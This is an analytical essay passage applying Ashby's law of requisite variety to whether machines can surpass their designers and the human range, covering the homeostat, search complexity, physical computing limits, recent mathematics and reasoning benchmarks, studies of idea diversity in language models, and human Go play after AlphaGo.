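No one has proved that machines can solve any problem that people couldn't solve with unlimited time and help, or the reverse. But people's speed and memory are still limited, and in practice those limits can matter just as much as being unable to solve a problem at all. Someone who added five-digit numbers day and night for 80 years would complete about 360 million sums, while the billion-a-second processor would do as many in about a third of a second. As Deutsch says, that person could use a computer instead, but then the computer would be doing the work the person couldn't finish.

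## Can people build a machine with a wider range than their own?

Step 6 of the argument is that a machine can perform more selection than its designers put into it. This is a stronger claim than that a machine can be faster than its designers. A processor does a lifetime of sums in a third of a second, but its designers chose its method and could check any single sum. Ashby had two answers to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can. In 1952 he argued that a machine can learn things from its surroundings that its designer never knew. In the 1956 paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, where he took up the objection, he added that a designer's small choice can set off a much larger one.

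### A chess player that learns from its games

In a 1952 paper, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the person who wrote its program. But a machine can do that just by applying its designer's rules faster and more accurately. Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it. As Conant notes in his introduction, the "Argument from Design" for the existence of God assumes that this is impossible.

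Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* contrasts two chess programs. If the programmer lists all the "good" moves, the program can play no better than the programmer. If the program instead works out alternatives and records what succeeded and what failed, it can eventually make better decisions than its programmer.

Suppose a poor player builds a machine that plays by the rules, varies its style of play at random and keeps the variations that win more often. The random source produces ideas that the designer would never have had, but only the results of the games show which ones are good. If every game ends in a win or a loss, each result carries at most 1 bit, so 10,000 games can supply up to 10,000 bits that the designer didn't have. Selection still requires information, which the machine gets from its opponents. Conant therefore counts the environment as part of the machine's true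 designer.

Results alone are a crude guide, though. A loss after forty moves doesn't show which move was the mistake, and a machine that discards all forty will discard some good ones. Ashby seems to have seen this kind of problem, since a summary in his journal, listed on ashby.info, notes that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much".

### Choosing something that will do the choosing

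Ashby's second answer begins with a mistake he thought medieval engineers must often have made: concluding that no machine could amplify human power because they knew a lever gives out no more work than a person puts in. A stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal into a furnace. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but burning the coal releases far more energy than he uses to lift it.

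Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates thousands of stones from the soil so that the gardener doesn't have to pick them out. Company directors likewise appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

Ashby quantified this with the example of a telephone call. He needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green, so choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory that lists 50,000 others, which is a selection of $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. Both select the same plumber, but from sets of very different sizes.

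The example shows that a small selection can trigger a larger one, but it doesn't show that the secretary found anything Ashby couldn't have. He could have looked up the number himself, and he needed only one bit because he already knew the plumbers' names. His example of an economic problem is closer to what he wanted. People specify that unemployment must stay below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year. The machine then has to find a way of organising society that meets these conditions. People can tell whether the conditions are met even if they don't know how to meet them.

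Krippendorff says that designers put their intelligence into a machine by building it and choosing its criterion. They don't need to know all the alternatives, but the criterion has to be right because the machine will accept anything that meets it. For example, a government could satisfy Ashby's condition on unemployment by deporting everyone without a job.

### Selection by equilibrium

To build a machine for the second stage, Ashby used the fact that two connected systems can stay at rest together only if each can rest in the conditions the other provides. Let X be the system with the problem, such as an economy, and S the solving machine. The designer builds S so that it can rest only when X meets the required condition. If X settles in a state that doesn't meet it, S stays active and pushes X out of that state, which Ashby described as a power of veto. The two systems can therefore stay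 at rest together only when X meets the condition.

He proved a short theorem showing that if the process reaches a permanent state, that state is a solution. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a solution exists or that the machine will reach one in a reasonable time.

The homeostat, the machine of four linked units that Ashby built in 1948, works on this principle:

1. Each unit has a needle, and the position of the needle controls a current to the other three units. When one needle moves, it therefore pushes the others.
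2. The required condition is that all four needles rest at the centre.
3. If a needle strays too far, a switch changes its unit's settings to new ones taken from a table of random numbers. The settings determine how strongly, and in which direction, the other units push the needle.
4. The needles move again under the new settings. If any of them still strays, the switch changes the settings again.
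5. Once the needles settle at the centre, the switches stop, and the machine keeps the settings that worked.

A bystander could set the connections any way they liked, and the machine would start trying new settings to restore stability. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations without working out which ones would succeed in each case. If one combination in a thousand works for a particular arrangement, the machine takes about a thousand trials on average to find one, which is a selection of about 10 bits. The information for that selection comes from whether the machine's needles settle.

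A critic could say that the random settings still came from the designer. Ashby replied that a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table and supply variation that nobody had chosen. The machine would let the noise through until the needles settled and then shut it out.

Keeping four needles in the middle was a modest intellectual achievement for the homeostat, but the method doesn't depend on that task or on special hardware. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, quotes a 1946 letter in which Turing told Ashby that a digital computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" as Ashby had described. Nobody would have to rebuild the computer, because with suitable instructions it could model any other machine. Greif traces Ashby's method to Darwin's idea that variation is random and the environment determines what survives.

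### How long does the search take?

Ashby thought it very important to answer the objection that such a machine would take too long to be of any use. He imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. In an economic problem, the components might be wage rates and levels of investment. If the machine can test only complete combinations, there are

$$100^{1000}=10^{2000}$$

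of them, which would take about $3\times10^{1992}$ years at one a second. Testing a trillion combinations a second would reduce the exponent only from 1992 to 1980. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most $1{,}000\times100=100{,}000$ trials. At one a second, that takes a little over a day.

The lower bound is the time needed to write the answer in binary, which takes $\log_2 N$ signals for $N$ possibilities. Here that is about 6,644 signals, or less than two hours at one a second. The same problem could take two hours, a day or practically forever, depending on what the machine learns from each trial.

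Herbert Simon illustrated the difference in 1962 with a safe that has ten dials of 100 positions each. If the lock is silent, a burglar can expect to try half of the $10^{20}$ combinations. If each dial clicks at the right number, the burglar needs only about 50 trials per dial, or 500 altogether. Ciphers are designed so that a nearly correct key gives no sign that it is close. A typical key has 128 binary digits, which anyone could write down in about two minutes, but someone who tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 5 trillion years on average to find it.

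Many problems lie between these extremes. If Ashby's thousand components affect one another only in groups of four, there are 250 groups with 100 million combinations each, or 25 billion trials in all. These would take about 800 years at one a second but only seven hours at a million a second, so a faster machine can make such problems practical to solve.

Ashby expected social and economic problems to break up at least partly in this way, because many variables in a real system don't affect each other much of the time. When one part affects another without being affected in return, a solver can settle the first part and then the second. Ashby also cited Shannon's discovery that covering every possible switching function would take an enormous number of electrical switching elements, but that the functions engineers wanted were much simpler than most of the possible ones.

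Continuity also helps. If a small change to an aircraft's wing makes a small difference to its lift, a designer can see which direction is better and keep going that way. Ashby contrasted this with chess, where moving a rook by one square may win or lose the game. He warned that chess might therefore be a misleading test of a mechanical brain.

But a machine that always moves in the better direction can get stuck. Suppose a problem has two switches. The score is 0.5 when both are off, 0 when only one is on and 1 when both are on. A machine that starts with both off, changes one at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the best setting. In the late 1950s, R. M. Friedberg at IBM tried to have a computer evolve simple programs by trial and error, which took about a thousand times as long as picking programs at random. Ashby had shown that search need not be hopeless, but he had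 no general method for making it fast and claimed only that the possibility was still open.

### Machines that outplayed their designers

Later programs settled whether a machine can outplay its designers. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to play draughts better than the person who wrote its program. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, given only the rules of Go, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and it played far better than any of its designers.

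These programs needed much better ways of searching than the homeostat's. Continuity has been especially useful. To train a neural network, engineers measure its error and calculate, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. They then adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. A network with a million parameters would have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states even if each parameter had only two values, but training follows a single path through them.

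Many newer systems also follow the two-part design that Krippendorff describes, in which one part produces candidates and another selects among them. For example, a language model can write a hundred versions of a program, and a computer can test which ones work. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, an essay that connects Ashby's 1956 paper with language models, argues that everything depends on how efficiently a system can tell good from bad. The essay holds that human brains are much better at this than present machines, and bets that AI will not solve the management problems of large organisations.

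That bet is more plausible for management than for programming. A test can show within seconds that a program is wrong, but a company may wait years to learn whether a reorganisation helped, and even then it can't know what would have happened without it. People also have difficulty learning from such poor feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and livestock judges performed well and parole officers and stockbrokers badly. Forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it was right. An analyst who judges a series of unique political crises may never find out which judgements were right. A machine with no better feedback than the analyst's has no obvious way to learn more.

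Some events may be unpredictable however much a forecaster learns. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that uncertainty builds up so fast as we look ahead that more computing power eventually stops helping, which limits how much intelligence is useful. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* acknowledges such a limit but argues that there is no reason to think people are close to it. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best volunteers were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most of the volunteers therefore fell well short of what was possible, but the result doesn't show how far a machine could improve on the best of them.

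### How much room is there above the brain?

In 1977 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with nervous systems in *Intelligent Machines* and concluded that brains were about a million times more powerful. He thought researchers were ignoring the gap, partly out of wishful thinking. Computers have since become so much faster that raw computing power is no longer an obvious obstacle, though nobody knows exactly how much computation a brain performs. The physical constraints that limit brains have not limited the growth of computers.

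One of these constraints is the speed of signals. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, while optical fibres carry them at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two million times as fast. The fastest nerve signals take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and in that time a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A computer, which doesn't have to fit inside a skull, could therefore fill a building, or several cities, and still send messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

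Copying may matter just as much. A medical school has to train each doctor separately, and most of what a doctor learns from experience disappears when that doctor dies. A trained neural network is a list of numbers, so its owner can run a thousand exact copies given enough computers. But the copies share blind spots, so all of them may make a mistake that one of a thousand doctors would have caught.

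Sandberg reviews the physical limits on very large computers, which include memory density, the heat they have to get rid of and, for the largest, their own gravity. Communication delay is another limit, and it grows with size. Even light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the width of the earth, and a processor running at three billion cycles a second goes through more than 120 million cycles in that time. An earth-sized computer whose parts had to wait for one another at every step would be slower than a laptop.

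Bremermann's limit, which gives a maximum rate of computation for each gram of matter, is far above all of this. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that it comes from Einstein's relation between mass and energy and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The first gives the total energy in a gram, $mc^2$, and the second limits how finely anyone can distinguish levels of energy in a given time. Dividing by Planck's constant $h$ gives

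$$\frac{mc^2}{h}\approx\frac{9\times10^{13}\ \text{joules}}{6.6\times10^{-34}\ \text{joule-seconds}}\approx1.4\times10^{47}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

Bremermann rounded this up to $2\times10^{47}$ and presented it as a conjecture.

Heat is a much tighter limit for ordinary computers. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules of heat. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second, compared with the $10^{50}$ or so that Bremermann's limit would allow for its mass. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power as a brain. In principle a computer could avoid much of the heat by never erasing anything, but nobody has built a practical one that does.

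According to *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, Ashby connected Bremermann's limit with the control of systems in 1964. One of his examples was a square grid of 400 lamps, each either on or off. The grid has $2^{400}$ patterns, or about $10^{120}$. *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* gives a limit of $10^{93}$ bits for an earth-sized computer, so no such computer could have examined every pattern. *Transcomputational Problems* (2015) notes that the exponent for the known universe is less than 30 higher, so even a computer of that size could not have examined every pattern on a grid of 21 rows of 21 lamps.

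*Transcomputational Problems* disputes that Bremermann's limit is really a limit, and for many tasks it isn't. Choosing one pattern for a grid of 400 lamps takes only 400 bits, one for each lamp. If someone can say which lamps should be on, a child could set the grid in a few minutes. Physical limits leave room for machines that compute far more than the brain does, but a machine will get much further by finding structure in a problem than by using that extra capacity for trial and error.

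### An argument that ordinary designs can't store enough variety

Nikolić used Ashby's law to argue that the usual kinds of AI could not reach human intelligence with any reasonable amount of hardware. He classified systems by the number of levels at which they adapt. A "T2" system has two levels, a network that responds to inputs and a learning rule that slowly changes the network. A "T3" system has a third level between these, which uses stored concepts to readjust the network in less than a second. Nikolić believed that the brain is a T3 system and that deep learning produces only T2 systems.

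Nikolić counted $4.6\times10^{14}$ bits for the brain's synapses and concluded that a T2 brain that had stopped learning could have only about $10^{15}$ states. That is fewer than the $10^{16}$ combinations of four familiar objects, even before counting differences in size, colour and angle. In a T3 system, the varieties of the two upper levels multiply, and he calculated that they could produce $10^{22}$ states. He wrote that a brain without the extra level would have to weigh 15 million kilograms to have that many.

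Nikolić confuses bits with possibilities, as he did in his count of sentences, and so arrives at a huge overestimate. Going from $10^{15}$ to $10^{22}$ states takes only 24 more bits, which six more synapses would supply at his figure of 4.6 bits each.

Perhaps he meant that the brain compares what it sees with stored templates, and that $4.6\times10^{14}$ bits can't hold more than that many templates. That limit would apply to a system that kept a separate entry for every scene or sentence. But long multiplication shows that a system that combines parts by rules needs far fewer entries. A system that can recognise 10,000 kinds of object doesn't need a separate template for every group of four objects.

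Later machines also count against the argument. Nikolić gave Go as an example of a task at which people were much better than machines, because people can match so many patterns at once. Within a year, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo used deep neural networks and search to beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Nikolić also thought that a T2 network the size of the brain could not tell five-word sentences apart in most cases. Language models do this easily, and Kimi K2 does so with an estimated storage less than a hundredth of what he assumed for the brain.

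It may be reasonable to call language models T3 systems, since they process each word differently depending on the words around it. But engineers built them with deep learning, which Nikolić advised researchers to look beyond. Whether they are T2 or T3, his calculation doesn't identify anything an artificial system couldn't do.

### The premise that Ashby's law doesn't supply

Ashby showed that a machine need not share its designer's limits. That doesn't establish that the machine will surpass its designer, and neither does his law, because it applies in the same way to brains and machines. Step 7 needs the further premise that people can enlarge a machine's capacity but not that of a single brain.

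This premise is true of present biology and engineering. An adult brain grows few if any new cells. Training improves how a person uses it, and notebooks and computers help from outside, but nobody knows how to add a second brain's worth of cells and connect them so that they work. Engineers routinely connect thousands of processors. If surgeons or geneticists someday learned to enlarge brains, the premise would be weaker and Ashby's comparison with breeding stronger slaves would be less convincing.

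The premise is also about one brain, so it doesn't show that machines can outgrow humanity as a whole. Humanity can add brains too, but slowly. The world's population took 48 years to double from 4 billion to 8 billion, and each new person needed many years of education. The owner of a trained model can double the copies as fast as technicians can install the computers to run them.

However, more capacity doesn't guarantee more selection. A chess program with ten times as much memory plays no better if the extra memory holds nothing useful. To have a wider range than its builders, a machine must also get information they lack, find the structure in its problems and have a way to tell when it has succeeded.

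## Do present artificial systems exceed the human range?

According to step 8 of the argument, some artificial systems of 2025 and 2026 already have a wider range than people in speed, difficulty, breadth or diversity of output. Speed is easy to settle, since computers are far faster than people at arithmetic. For the other three, the answer depends on the task and on whether we compare the system with an average person, the best specialist or a large group. It also helps to know how much people differ from one another.

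### How wide is the human range?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we exaggerate the differences between human minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, he says the everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He prefers a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He argues that all human brains have the same parts, so they differ far less from one another than from a chimpanzee's. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander explains that if this is right, a machine might reach the level of an average person on 1 January and Einstein's on 2 January.

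AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of progress in AI, looked at how long machines took in practice. It reports the figures below in *The range of human intelligence* and in articles on chess (2020), Go (2020), image classification (2020) and StarCraft.

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 |
| Draughts | good amateur to world class | about 40 |
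| Go | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs | untrained to trained person | 3 |

Chess programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play, so they spent most of their history within the human range. That range is wide. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 on the Elo scale and the highest rating any person has reached at 2,882. Under the Elo formula, the beginner could expect to score about one point in 160,000 games against a player with that rating. Human ability also varies widely outside games. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

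Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could both be right, because he compares how brains are built, while AI Impacts compares how well people perform and how long engineers took to match them. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts uses a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely crawl, to explain why similar construction doesn't imply similar performance. A slow rocket car may need only an afternoon's work on its fuel tank, because the rest of its design is nearly the same as a fast one's. An engineer whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations might make one person much less able than another with nearly the same brain. We could then infer little from the similarity of their brains about how quickly a machine could get from the first person's level to the second's.

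The number of years machines took to cross the human range is also an imperfect measure of how wide that range is, because it depends on how fast computers were improving and how many people were working on the task. Most of the cases are board games, which AI Impacts acknowledges may be unusual. The evidence shows that human ability varies widely in chess and Go, but not that machines must take decades to cross the human range in other fields.

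Alexander suggests another reason machines might stay near the human level for a long time. A self-driving car may judge distances and react better than any driver, but cope worse with ice or animals on the road. Its overall performance can then fall within the human range even if few of its abilities do.

### Is there one scale to exceed?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many separate dimensions. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but they are much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

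Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 90 for mathematics and 20 for handling household objects, while a person scores 50 and 60. The machine has the higher overall score only if mathematics counts for more than half of the total.

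Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a system can do much else.

This is a good reason not to give one overall verdict, but Kelly goes too far in calling the comparison meaningless. If a machine did at least as well as people on every task and better on some, it would be ahead however we weighted the tasks. We can also compare scores on any single task that we define clearly enough.

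### Difficult mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. When the research organisation Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in the meantime Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set to 43.

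The people who write such a test need to know the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a machine solves problems people can't. It is better evidence of breadth, because the problems come from many branches of mathematics, and a specialist in one branch might need weeks of study before attempting a problem from another.

Unsolved problems are a better test of difficulty, but it is not always clear whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he had misread a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, where "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. AI tools produced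 original solutions within months. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that they had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on their own. But Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and many have received little attention, so solving one doesn't necessarily mean succeeding where experts had failed.

OpenAI made far larger claims on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. If each group answers one problem, the groups cover about 9 per cent of the problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have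 a real part of exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker result, that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports.

Mathematicians have not yet checked most of these results. About 42 per cent of the main ones have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI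 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have solved three more long-standing problems. It published the model's work on two but is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework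 used in particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until others can read that proof, it is not evidence of what machines can do.

Even if the results are correct, some are weaker evidence of a wider range than others. Some of the October questions were so specific that mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself, and solving a problem that nobody has tried doesn't show that people couldn't solve it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show where its limits are.

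The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence because mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. However, Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes allegations by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, that OpenAI used their ideas and then spent about US$15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies the allegations. If they are true, the system had a good deal of human help and far more resources than a typical mathematician.

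The best systems have very probably solved some problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. Their range in mathematics is therefore wider than any one person's in both difficulty and breadth, at least with the computing power their owners give them. This doesn't show that people could never have found the proofs or can't understand them. One mathematician quoted in the Information Age article said a manuscript on one of his favourite problems was unintelligible and would have gone "straight into the bin" at a journal, but bad writing can make even a simple argument unreadable.

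### Learning the rules of a new environment

People can often work out how to play an unfamiliar video game without instructions, and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can do the same. A system has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every environment in the test. Systems lose points for unnecessary actions, because the scoring squares the ratio of the human benchmark's number of actions to the system's. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the benchmark on a level gets 1 per cent for that level.

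When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for Astra from the same day in September. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model has in view. Astra got the lower score with the foundation's standard harness and the higher one with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's record of what had happened so far.

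Which score matters depends on the question. Comparing different companies' models requires the same harness for each, and the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for that comparison. But if the question is whether an artificial system can do what people do, the harness should count as part of the system, just as Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind. On that basis, Astra has matched people on this test but not exceeded them, since both solve every environment.

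Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September, up from a best score of 0.5 per cent in March. That rise also took far less time than the decades machines needed in chess. Its speed fits Yudkowsky's picture better than the board games do, although an ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure how many people a system could beat.

### Long tasks and research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the human time for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from a curve of the form

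$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half. If $\beta$ is 0.86, a model with a horizon of 16 hours completes tasks of about three hours 80 per cent of the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). It later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. Kelly wrote that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence. This doubling is some evidence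 of it, though only for one kind of task.

A time horizon is based on how long people take to solve problems, so it can show how much of the human range a machine covers, but not that the machine solves harder problems than people do. People finish projects that take months or years, for which METR has no comparable measurements.

Success is harder to define in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

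Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge rival work on their own question harshly. Astra, which came out later, might do better. But poor feedback may partly explain the results, since an agent can quickly test its code but not whether an experiment addresses the right question. The evidence so far does not show that machines exceed good researchers at carrying a project from a question to a convincing result.

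### Variety of answers

Diversity of output is the sense of range closest to Ashby's variety. A language model can produce more text than any group of people, but the text may repeat the same few ideas.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from people's conversations with chatbots. They put 100 of these to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each model to each question. They compared the answers using an *embedding*, which converts a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content or wording usually get similar lists, and two texts with nearly identical lists score close to 1. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, while answers to unrelated questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average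 scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

These similarity scores are high partly because the answers are about the same thing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61 per cent scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So answers converge, but much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated questions suggests.

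Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to, a method that doesn't depend on embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. They converted the spread of labels into an effective number of ideas, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, or about 0.9 bits, which is less than the one bit of a fair coin flip. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece and might do so just as often. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

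In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors, then had three models write metaphors in the role of each participant. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, including people who had taken ideas from an AI. The best model reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people working without AI. Making the models choose words more randomly increased diversity only up to a point. GPT-4o mini got past that point, but about one word in seven was gibberish. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and its models were not the strongest available by late 2026.

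Embeddings may also exaggerate the gap between people and models. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) report that two human suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity because the wording differed. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by a model, scored 0.71. The researchers therefore sorted ideas by exercise setting, psychological need and type of product, giving 810 possible combinations. They asked 99 people for ten fitness products each and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 sessions. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89.

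The gap came from differences between sessions. Within a session, each new idea added about one new category on average for both people and the model, so one model session was about as varied as one person. But the model's sessions tended to start with ideas from the same few categories, while people's starting ideas differed more. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered about 14 categories, GPT-4o's about 9 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's about 4.

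Deng and colleagues then gave each GPT-4o session a different ordinary person to imitate, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. That alone raised the total to 208 combinations, matching the people's total. When they also told the model to write short titles first and revise them to be more different, its ideas became more diverse than people's. In Ashby's terms, the researchers supplied some of the variety that the model lacked and that people bring themselves. Choosing one of 99 characters provides about 6.6 bits per session.

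Other studies also give mixed results. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used words more evenly than any model when completing sentences, but one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 did better than people at word association. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) notes that people produced more varied ideas in some experiments and machines did in others.

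Models can also make people's work more alike, depending on the task. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports a programming experiment in which people's solutions to algorithm problems were 45 per cent closer together when they had a language model's help. The experiment found no such effect when people designed whole systems, perhaps because that task has more reasonable solutions.

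A model given an ordinary prompt usually produces a narrower range of ideas than a large group of people, though not necessarily a narrower range than one person. With varied prompts, it can match or exceed a group's range on at least one task.

### What Go players did after AlphaGo

A machine that beats every person at a task shows that better performance was possible, but not that people had reached their own limit. The history of Go after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 suggests they hadn't.

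*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, compares 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of human moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that no one had made before in the same position, and those new moves became better. This improvement matters because novelty alone is easy, as Ashby said of ideas.

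Sukwoong Choi and colleagues similarly found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025) that professionals made fewer and smaller errors once they could train with such programs. Younger players improved more.

Players may have memorised some of the better moves from the programs, and a program used to rate moves will rate moves like its own more highly. But these programs beat every professional, so their ratings are probably accurate. Memorising a move also isn't enough to win, because the player still has to handle the unfamiliar positions that follow.

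Professional players' brains cannot have changed much in those few years, so the players must already have had the capacity to play better. They had lacked information about which moves were good, and decades of games against one another had not supplied it. Their earlier results were thus a poor guide to the limits of human ability in Go, even though the programs remained stronger than any professional.

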